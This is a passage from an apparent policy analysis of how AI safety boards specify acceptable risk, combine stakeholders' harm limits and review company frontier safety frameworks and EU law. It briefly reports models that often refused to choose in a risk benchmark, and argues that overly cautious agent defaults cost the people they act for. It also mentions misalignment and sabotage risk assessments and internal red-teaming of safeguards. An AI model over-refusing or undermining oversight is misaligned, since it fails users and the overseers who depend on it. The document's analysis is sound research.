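|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
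| Z | 3.5 | 9 | 3.95 | 8 |

Although Z causes fewer breaches than X, it is worse at every weight in the range, so the board can reject it. X is better than Y at low weights and worse at high ones, so the board has to choose between them by a vote or some other legitimate procedure, and say that the harms alone did not decide the choice.

### Does refusing to quantify avoid a trade-off?

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any severity scale covering deaths, distress and threats to democracy involves "implicit commensuration", which means treating different kinds of harm as comparable. They also note that such scales favour harms that are easy to count. These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but weaker reasons to do without one, because the board still has to decide how to spend its budget.

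If the board refuses to compare privacy with health, its spending decisions will still trade one against the other, and may do so inconsistently without the board noticing. Suppose that in spring it can afford either a check that prevents 10 hospital admissions or one that prevents 500 privacy breaches, and it chooses to prevent the admissions. In autumn, for the same money, it chooses to prevent 400 breaches instead of 12 admissions. The spring decision implies that a breach is at most 0.02 times as bad as an admission, and the autumn decision implies that it is at least 0.03 times as bad. The opposite choices would have prevented 2 more admissions and 100 more breaches at no extra cost.

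Refusing to quantify avoids a trade-off when the harms don't compete, for example when the board can do both checks. It can also be reasonable when the board has no authority to set the exchange rate between harms. A company shouldn't decide how much privacy the public gives up for security, and a published price for violations could look like permission to commit them. The €400 award compensated someone for an unlawful act but didn't give the Commission the right to repeat it for the same price.

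The AI Act makes some of these trade-offs in words. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, so only those benefits override the ban. Anyone can read the exception and object to it. Refusal conceals a trade-off when the decision-maker doesn't record what it gave up. A board that dislikes numbers can keep that record in words and check past decisions for contradictions like the one between spring and autumn.

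| Difficulty | Usable form of specification | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms | Limit on the share of users affected each year, or a budget shared by all releases | Each release passes while the yearly total keeps rising |
| A continuing harm with no clear start | Alarm for unusual increases, plus a fixed ceiling | The baseline rises at every reset, or the indicator improves while users do not |
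| A catastrophe with a wide range of probabilities | Mean probability, with the evidence for the upper end | A small change to the upper end reverses the decision |
| A possible fat tail | Stated maximum harm, with the calculation repeated for larger accidents | Every larger accident adds more expected harm than the last |
| No defensible probability | Cap on exposure, with expansion in stages | The cap rises before the evidence arrives |
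| Harm to a right or to dignity | Constructed scale with a limit at each level | Independent raters disagree, or someone averages the levels |
| A right that people won't trade | Fixed limit, with any exceptions in writing | Unwritten exceptions appear, or tiny differences decide every case |
| Harms that people can't compare | Range of weights, with a recorded choice among the remaining options | Reversing two past decisions would have reduced both harms |

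## Deciding whose acceptability counts

Interviews and panels usually give the safety board several acceptability functions. The board then has to decide whose view sets the limit, and how to combine the views if more than one person's should count.

### Users, bystanders and public authorities

A user has the best claim to set the acceptability function for risks that only she bears. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine tests that philosophers have proposed for acceptable risk. Under one of them, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if she has voluntarily consented after being fully informed of the risks and benefits. To meet this test, a user of the health assistant must know roughly how often it harms people and have some other way to get advice.

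A user's consent doesn't cover anyone else. A parent may ask the assistant how much medicine to give a child, and a patient who takes too much of a sedative may then drive. Suppose 30% of serious harms fall on people other than the user. At a rate of 0.8 per 10,000 conversations, the service with a million users would then injure about 1,200 bystanders a year, none of whom agreed to the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that goes 30 mph over the speed limit because its user hates being late, which endangers everyone else on the road.

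If every bystander had to consent in advance, a single refusal would block the release. Van de Poel notes that several authors consider the consent test too strict for collective risks for this reason. Someone therefore has to decide on the bystanders' behalf. The company knows the system best, but it profits from the release. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have moral duties to everyone their products affect, and may have to restrict the risks that users can choose. They also worry that a few companies would make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can't remove a company's model the way they can remove a president who takes too many risks.

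A public authority therefore has the better claim to set the limit on harm to others, and users can make their own choices within that limit. For example, the assistant could let an adult turn on dosing advice for herself but not for her children.

### Three limits and four ways to combine them

Suppose a group representing patients' families proposes limiting the total rate of serious harms to 0.5 per 10,000 conversations, a users' group proposes 1, and the company proposes 2. Users suffer 70% of the harms, family members and other bystanders suffer 30%, and the company suffers none.

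| Rule | Combined limit | Serious harms a year at the limit | Do A and B pass on their mean rate of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.17 | 5,800 | Yes |
| Median | 1 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Average weighted by exposure | 0.85 | 4,250 | Yes |
| Veto for each stakeholder | 0.5 | 2,500 | No |

Averaging gives everyone some influence, but it rewards exaggeration. If the company claims that its limit is 4.5, the average rises to 2, the limit it actually wants. The families can't exaggerate as far in the other direction, because the lowest limit they can claim is zero, which would bring the average down only to 1.83.

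The median is much harder to manipulate this way. The company's limit is already above it, so claiming 4.5 doesn't change the median. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people on either side feel, and it would stay at 1 even if the families' limit were 0.01. It also depends on who is on the board. If the company persuades the board to admit two trade associations that also want a limit of 2, the median becomes 2.

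Under a veto, the strictest limit applies. This protects the families completely, but it also lets them claim a lower limit than they really hold to bargain for something else. A rival company with a seat could block every release. Like the strictest precautionary rule, a veto does not count the injuries the assistant would have prevented.

Weighting by exposure gives the company no say over injuries that other people suffer, which seems right, but someone has to decide what counts as exposure. If the company persuades the board that its risk of lawsuits deserves a fifth of the weight, the limit rises from 0.85 to 1.08. The rule also gives large groups more weight than small ones that face a high risk, since a few thousand very vulnerable patients make up only a small share of the total.

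The board could average the stakeholders' functions instead of their limits. Averaging the three step functions produces a staircase that scores 1 for rates up to 0.5, two thirds up to 1, one third up to 2, and 0 above 2. The staircase still shows that the stakeholders disagree, but it gives model B an expected score of 0.66 and model A 0.63. As with a single strict limit, the less-tested model, B, benefits because it has a 24% chance of meeting the families' limit, against 5% for A.

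A better arrangement is to set a separate limit on the harm to each exposed group, using the median within that group. The company could then argue about costs and benefits without voting on how many injuries other people should accept.

### Searching for an option that everyone accepts

A veto is easier to live with if the board can change what is on offer. Suppose the company adds a cautious version of the assistant, model C, which refers every dosing question to a pharmacist and causes 0.2 serious harms per 10,000 conversations. The users' group finds C too limited and wants at least 40% of conversations to go to model A. If a share x goes to A, the overall harm rate is

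0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

The families accept this up to a rate of 0.5, so x can be at most 50%. Any share between 40% and 50% therefore satisfies both groups, although neither A nor C does alone. Mixing A with B would not help, because both have a mean rate of 0.8.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find such a mix when stakeholders only say yes or no to each proposal. In their model, stakeholder i gives each option j a score u between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τ. A mix gives each option a probability x, and the stakeholder accepts it if

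x₁uᵢ₁ + x₂uᵢ₂ + … + xₘuᵢₘ ≥ τᵢ

In one example, each of three options fails to meet the standard of at least one of three stakeholders. A mix of 25% of the first option, 60% of the second and 15% of the third gives the stakeholders average scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, slightly above their standards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

The method for learning one stakeholder's standard starts with a question about each option by itself. Between an option she rejects and one she accepts, her answer changes from no to yes at a single point, which the method finds by repeatedly halving the range. If scores and standards come in steps of 0.1, finding each point takes at most eight questions, so a menu of three options takes at most 19 in total.

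Not everyone has to answer questions at this length. The method proposes a mix that fits the standards learned so far, and the remaining stakeholders say whether they accept it. When somebody says no, the method learns that person's standard and proposes a new mix. In the table, n is the number of stakeholders, m the number of options and ε the step size. The counts omit constant factors.

| Task | Number of yes-or-no questions |
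|---|---|
| Learn one stakeholder's standard | m log(1/ε) |
| Find a mix or show that none exists, worst case | n² + nm log(1/ε) |
| The same with random sampling of stakeholders, on average | nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε) |
| Least that any correct method needs in the worst case | (n − min(n, m)) + (min(n, m) − 1) log(1/ε) |

Random sampling helps most when there are few options and a great many stakeholders, because only a tiny share of the stakeholders then have to answer the long series of questions. The last line shows that the number of questions must grow with the number of stakeholders, whatever the method. Even a single stakeholder can require a number of questions proportional to m, the number of options.

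If no mix satisfies everyone, the method proves that none exists and can identify a group of at most m stakeholders whose standards conflict. In the health example, this would happen if the users' group wanted 60% of conversations to go to A. The users' standard would then conflict with the families' standard, and the company would know that it has to make A safer or C more useful. Choo and colleagues think the right response is to change the menu rather than search longer.

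The board could settle for the mix that satisfies the most stakeholders, but Choo and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently, even when all the scores and standards are known. With three stakeholders, the board can find the mix by hand.

The guarantees depend on people answering honestly and consistently, and judging a mix by its average score. A family group that rejects a mix it finds acceptable can push the search towards a stricter one, and Choo and colleagues do not address such tactics. A stakeholder who cares about the worst case may also reject a mix with an acceptable average. The method is most useful for committees that already work by approving or rejecting proposals, as long as their members have no strong reason to answer dishonestly.

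### One known victim or many small risks

A limit on the total harm rate does not restrict who suffers the harm. At a rate of 0.8, the assistant causes about 4,000 serious harms a year. If the risk is spread evenly over a million users, each has a 0.4% chance of serious harm per year. If the assistant's errors all concern kidney disease and affect only 10,000 dialysis patients, each patient's chance is 40%. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but many people would accept the first and reject the second.

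Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, observe that expected harm alone often fails to explain the policies that governments choose. They propose that people distort probabilities before adding them up. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, express the idea as a formula. If person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, the weighted harm of a policy is

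w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

With w(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected harm. Heidari and colleagues use a weighting function that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. The weights in the table are invented. The third column uses w(0.5) = 0.45 and w(0.0001) = 0.001, and the fourth assumes that people treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 as zero.

| Who bears one expected harm | No weighting | Small probabilities exaggerated | Small probabilities ignored |
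|---|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people, 50% each | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 people, 1 in 10,000 each | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The spread-out risk looks either ten times as bad as the certain injury or no problem at all. Beckers and colleagues point out that people's reactions in some cases make sense only if they exaggerate small probabilities, and in others only if they ignore them. The formula may help a board predict how the public will react, but it is a poor guide to what the board should do. With the exaggerated weights, following it would mean injuring one known person for certain rather than giving 10,000 people a tiny risk, although psychologists have found that people are especially troubled by singling out a victim.

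The formula also gives the same total regardless of who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, and note that we would feel quite differently if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were harmed at random. To see this difference, the board needs the harm rate for each group as well as the total.

There is a good argument that the board should simply add up the harms. With either assistant, 4,000 people are injured a year, and an injury hurts as much whether or not the victim belonged to a high-risk group. If the only way to spread the risk evenly raised the total to 4,500, fairness would mean 500 more injuries a year.

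Contractualists ask whether a rule is justifiable to each person, rather than summing harms and benefits across people. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes their dispute about when to ask this. On the ex ante view, each person judges the risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. A typical user could accept a 1 in 250 chance of injury if the assistant helps her enough, but a dialysis patient with a 40% chance could reasonably object. On the ex post view, the outcomes must be justifiable to the people who end up injured, so spreading the risk does less to answer their complaints.

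The ex ante view matches common reactions better, but under it a company can benefit from ignorance. If the company never finds out that dialysis patients are vulnerable, every user has the same 1 in 250 chance of harm on its evidence, and the objection disappears although the same people get hurt. A board that uses this view should therefore require the company to look for high-risk groups. The ex post view avoids that problem, but it can make almost any activity with enough participants unacceptable, since somebody will eventually be badly hurt.

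Under another test on van de Poel's list, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. By this test, the dialysis patients could accept a somewhat higher risk if they also benefited more from the assistant, but hardly 40%.

A compromise is to add up everyone's interests but give more weight to those of people who are worse off. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, derives this view from a principle about taking risks for others and the choices people would make if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* replies that her method can recommend choices that every rational individual opposes, and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil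 of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A board can give extra weight to the worse off without relying on this derivation, but it then has to defend the size of the weight directly.

### When the right moral theory is uncertain

A board member may be unsure whether to add up harms, protect the most vulnerable or insist on consent. One proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The decision-maker gives each moral theory a probability, scores every option under each theory and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Van de Poel tests the proposal on the example of a government considering a COVID-19 lockdown, using invented scores.

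| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The weighted average favours a full lockdown, but other rules that philosophers have proposed lead to different choices.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest weighted average score | Full |
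| Highest weighted average rank | Partial |
| Follow the most probable theory | Full |
| Compare the options in pairs | Partial |
| Option most likely to be morally permissible | None or full (a tie) |
| Option with the best worst score | None |

One of Van de Poel's two main objections to the weighted average is that the theories have no common scale, so nobody can say whether a libertarian's 60 means the same as a utilitarian's 60. In the example, doubling all the libertarian scores would raise the average for no lockdown to 38 and make that option win, even though no theory's ranking would change.

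Van de Poel also objects that the calculation can't justify the decision to the people it affects. A government can tell citizens that a lockdown protects the most vulnerable, and they can dispute that reason. Telling them that a full lockdown scored 31 is much less convincing. Defenders might reply that people accept election results on procedural grounds, but van de Poel answers that elections have a democratic legitimacy that one official's probabilities lack. This objection seems weaker than the one about scales, because a government could publish its reasons alongside the scores.

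Van de Poel instead proposes that decision-makers deliberate, treating the theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant. They could imagine looking back on the decision after each possible outcome, and try to avoid outcomes that would be unacceptable under any credible theory. The health assistant's board, for example, might imagine explaining to a parent why it released a model that recommended a fatal dose for her child. Moral uncertainty can also be a reason to choose a more flexible option. A trial limited to informed adults who ask only about themselves would meet much of the consent test and let the board stop early if the total harm were too high.

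Deliberation also has weaknesses, because two careful boards could reach opposite conclusions. Van de Poel acknowledges that he has not worked out a complete alternative and that there may be several acceptable outcomes or none. A board could reasonably calculate the scores as a check and investigate why the rules disagree, without being bound by any of them.

### Default risk attitudes for AI agents

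An AI agent that acts for a user with little supervision has to make risky choices, often without knowing how the user feels about risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* illustrates the problem with a choice between two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. Both choices seem reasonable, even for a patient who values every year equally.

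Buchak's principle, as Clatterbuck and colleagues quote it, is to assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless the person's own attitude is known. An agent following this principle to choose between the treatments would pick the certain loss. In Buchak's example, a driver discovers that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she could fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

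Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious can reasonably complain that he lost a chance of something he values. The example can justify caution only by assuming that losses matter more than gains, and that assumption is already risk-averse.

Caution does more harm when an agent makes the same choice many times. If 10,000 patients all get the certain treatment, they lose 20,000 years of life. If they all get the risky one and exactly a tenth of them do badly, they lose 18,000. The patients are then sure to lose 2,000 more years in total with the certain treatment, even though every one of them might prefer it. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off could still defend the certain treatment, because the risky one concentrates the loss on 1,000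 people.

The same is true of repeated choices for one person. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse. The average gain is $125 per toss (not $250, as their paper says). An agent that refused 100 such bets would give up $12,500 on average to avoid about a 7% chance of an overall loss. A cautious default makes more sense for a single choice that risks a large, irreversible loss than for a long series of small bets.

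Buchak considers the principle part of ordinary morality, but people's behaviour gives it only mixed support. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis in which people did not consistently defer to others' attitudes or consistently choose more cautiously for them. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution when choosing for future generations.

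Current AI models don't follow any single principle when weighing risks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure payment or a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, and the newer GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, close to risk neutral. Many of the newest models treated choices as purely numerical, even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, while Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to such gambles may not predict what agents do in real tasks, and they tested only even odds, not the small chances of disaster that matter most for safety.

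An agent needs a default less often if it can learn what its user wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment on choices between lotteries that compared learning from a person's past choices with following a prompt in which the person described their preferences. Either method could replace the default for risks to the user's own money or health, but it wouldn't give the agent permission to impose the same risks on a bystander.

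## What companies and laws specify now, and how to check a specification

AI companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, but their published safety frameworks rarely state how much. Most of these frameworks name capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. EU law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't set an acceptable level. A board writing its own specification therefore has few examples to follow and needs to know how to check its work.

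### What three companies state

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. The table's entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from that paper and reflect the versions in force in late 2025. The entry for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July.

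| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | How it describes the harm | Probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, such as AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Existential threats, or destabilised global systems | None stated |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
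| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | "Severe harm", undefined | None stated |

Once a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, the policy recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. It does promise a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

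Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't implement them. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some cases, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

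Acceptability under this policy therefore depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose five companies each add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each accepts its own 1% because the other four would go ahead anyway. If the risks are independent, the total yearly chance is about 4.9%, which none of them may have considered acceptable. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's policy requires both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision.

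Anthropic grades many risks in words. In headings in its August *Risk Report* (2026), it calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) "very unlikely", and says it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another 5% and 60%. If every unmitigated case ended in catastrophe, the first reader would calculate a risk of 0.2% and the second 2%. Anyone combining verbal grades first has to give each one a range of probabilities.

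### A release decision

Anthropic handled uncertainty without a numerical tolerance when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The case had to identify the main risks from misalignment and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

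The implicit acceptability function is a step function of capability instead of harm. This rule required an affirmative case only if the model was above the threshold. Anthropic's explanation gives no probability that Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, and the doubt led to an extra report rather than a lower score.

That was a reasonable response. If omitting a necessary report is 50 times as bad as writing an unnecessary one, the loss-ratio rule favours writing one whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 2%. But the threshold doesn't show how likely sabotage would have to be before Anthropic withheld a model, which an acceptability function would show.

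Anthropic has since gone further by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). The reason for the pause depends on how safeguards compare with capabilities, so a model could become unacceptable even if nobody had raised an estimate of harm. A company that pauses general release may still use its models internally. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about those decisions.

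### Risk tolerance in 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria that cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would get 54%.

Scores for setting a risk tolerance were especially low. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

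| Criterion | Best score | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a tolerance in words | 75% (Meta) | Meta lists outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
| States a tolerance as probability and severity | 10% | No company gives a probability it would accept |
| Seeks outside guidance on its tolerance | 10% (Google DeepMind) | Google DeepMind refers to research and industry forums |
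| Sets measurable limits for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company promises, for example, that under 1% of attempts to bypass them will succeed |
| Shows that safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Google DeepMind links security levels to specific threats |

xAI does give a figure for misuse: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But that is only a level of severity, with no probability attached.

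The totals are weak evidence about which company is safest. The evaluators checked whether each company's documents contain certain commitments, but didn't assess the quality of those commitments or the company's practice. They took their criteria from a 2025 paper whose lead author also worked on the evaluation, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability is much more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

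### Missing margins and totals

In a review of unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often apply capability thresholds without a safety margin, a gap left between the measured level and the limit to allow for error. Suppose a company's limit is 50% of a set of hacking tasks and its model completes 40%. If better prompting could add 15 percentage points, the model may already be over the limit.

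Companies also tend to judge each risk separately, without stating how they would judge the total. Older industries have methods for judging the total, such as a weighted sum or the principle "globally at least equivalent", which allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much. The health assistant's board could use this principle to accept more privacy breaches in return for fewer hospital admissions, provided it had a common scale for the two. Such a scale is much harder to find for biological weapons and loss of public trust.

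Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. A cautious default would be to fail any system that exceeds even one limit, and also to cap the total of all harms measured in the same unit, such as deaths.

### Why companies avoid numbers

Anthropic's main reason is that the science is immature. Its first policy required a sixfold scaling buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluation methods could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be, and it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its threshold for automated AI research also "has proven difficult to operationalize", and Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026.

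The evaluation gives this argument some support. A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would get only 39% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of analysis may not exist yet. But they reply that a company without a stated tolerance still applies one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an unstated tolerance hard to examine. A stated tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards.

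The companies have a good case about risk estimates but a weaker one about tolerances. A company could decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, even if it can't yet tell whether its model meets that limit. Immature science would then make the risk distribution wider, which is a reason for a larger safety margin. Koessler and colleagues propose using such a limit to set capability thresholds in advance, which would reduce the temptation to produce low estimates.

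The law may give companies another reason to stay vague. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own commitments. Breaking a numerical limit is easier to prove than failing to make a strong argument. A regulator could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring every company to state a number.

### What EU law asks for

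Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, to an acceptable level for each hazard and overall. The Act gives no number, so the provider has to make the first judgement about what is acceptable. These duties do not apply yet.

The final text of the Act combines elements of the two standards that Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared in the drafts, "as far as possible" and reasonableness. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, but the duty covers only risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

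In the health assistant example, model C, which refers every dosing question to a pharmacist, causes 0.2 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, against 0.8 for model A. A lower rate than A's is therefore technically feasible, so on a strict reading the company could not release A. The same reasoning would rule out C, since an assistant that refuses every question causes even less harm. On a reasonable reading, the company could release A if its dosing advice prevented enough harm to offset the additional 0.6 serious harms per 10,000 conversations. This seems the better reading, although it gives companies a reason to exaggerate benefits, so regulators would have reason to demand evidence for them.

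A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, or other criteria where tiers don't fit, and explain how they decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. They may express a risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a verbal grade such as "moderate".

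As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the code also requires a safety margin that allows for later changes in the model, weaknesses in the assessment and the failure of safeguards. The health assistant's board might allow 10% for later updates, 20% for harms that the follow-up missed and 10% for warnings that users learn to ignore. Together these give a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.45, and dividing the limit of 1 by that factor gives a working limit of about 0.69. Both A and B would then fail, because their mean rate is 0.8. The board should not also widen the risk distribution for the same errors, because that would count them twice.

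### Fixing the rule and testing it

Before anyone sees the test results, the board should write down the harm, the unit, the prior, the acceptability function, the decision rule and the minimum score. It should also name who may override the result, then date the document and give a copy to someone outside the company. The AI Act similarly requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand.

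The table shows why the order matters. Each figure is the rate the board would compare with its limit. For the three functions, this is the known rate that would get the same score as the model.

| Rule | A, flat prior | B, flat prior | A, prior favouring low rates | B, prior favouring low rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Concave function | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
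| Convex function | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 95% upper bound | 1.16 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.41 |

B is better in four of the eight comparisons, A is better in three, and they tie in one. If the company chose a rule and a prior after the test, it could justify whichever model it preferred.

One of Anthropic's safety goals is an example of advance commitment. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's archive of past goals, lists a goal dated 19 February 2026 to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and planned to compare the two sets of findings. It recorded in October that it had met the goal. The criterion was which findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which left the company some room for judgement when grading itself.

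A company can also commit to too much in advance. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations beforehand because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones might miss new risks. That is a good reason to let the tests change, but not the tolerance or the decision rule.

The next check is to vary the assumptions and see whether the decision changes. With a limit of 1, A passes under all three functions and both priors, so the board can decide whether A is good enough without settling the function's shape. The board still has to decide how much confidence it requires, because A fails on the 95% upper bound.

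How closely the test matches real use matters even more. With the flat prior, A fails under all three functions if real users' harder questions raise the harm rate by 30%. The board thought those questions might triple it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a fuller version of this check called robust decision making, which climate planners use to test options against many possible futures. Whether it suits advanced AI is still largely unknown.

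### Past cases and monitoring

The board should also apply its specification to past systems whose effects are now known. If the rule would have approved a product that the company later withdrew for harming patients, either the rule or the risk estimate needs revision. One bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, since unlikely harms sometimes happen, but repeated bad outcomes are evidence of a problem. Suppose the company estimated a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm for each of 20 past models. About one of the true rates should exceed its bound. If five or more do, the estimates were almost certainly too confident, because accurate, independent estimates would produce that result only about 0.3% of the time.

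A release record should give the harm to each exposed group as well as the total, and name who approved the limit. If an update prevents 500 serious harms a year among users but causes 400 more among their children and other bystanders, the total falls by 100. A record containing only the total would show this improvement but not the added harm to bystanders.

Review triggers are dates or events that require the board to conduct another review. Naver, a South Korean company, evaluates its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Most companies in the evaluation made little or no commitment to a schedule.

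The board can use its own risk distribution to calculate a trigger for stopping a pilot. In a pilot of 100,000 conversations, it should expect about eight serious harms from A. If the distribution is right, there is about a 4% chance of 15 or more. If the true rate is 2 per 10,000, that chance is about 90%. Stopping at 15 harms would therefore rarely end the pilot of a model as safe as expected, but would usually end the pilot of one much worse.

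Finally, the board should log every change with its date, the old and new wording, the reason and the person who approved it. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for faster AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating". They argue that without published reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because it lowered its standards.

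Anthropic does better in its log, explaining that under the July 2026 revision, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows. This resolves an ambiguity in a way that makes the threshold harder to reach, and readers can judge the argument. A board should also rerun its recent decisions under the new wording. If any decision would change, someone independent should review the new wording before it takes effect.

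### How the failures show

A reviewer can detect a favourable choice of unit or baseline by converting the result to a different one and checking whether the conclusion changes. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. Model A would look safer than a previous assistant whose harm rate was 1, but more dangerous than web searching if its rate was 0.5. A reviewer should ask for both comparisons and be suspicious if the baseline changes from one release to the next.

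A reviewer can compare dates to see whether a limit changed after the test results came in. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August omitted the thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that the results caused the change, but reviewers should look for it.

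Recalculating a result with its inputs at both ends of their plausible ranges can reveal false precision. Suppose a company reports a 0.37% yearly chance of catastrophe, which it calculated by multiplying three guesses. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 3%, so the second digit of 0.37% is meaningless and the first is nearly so.

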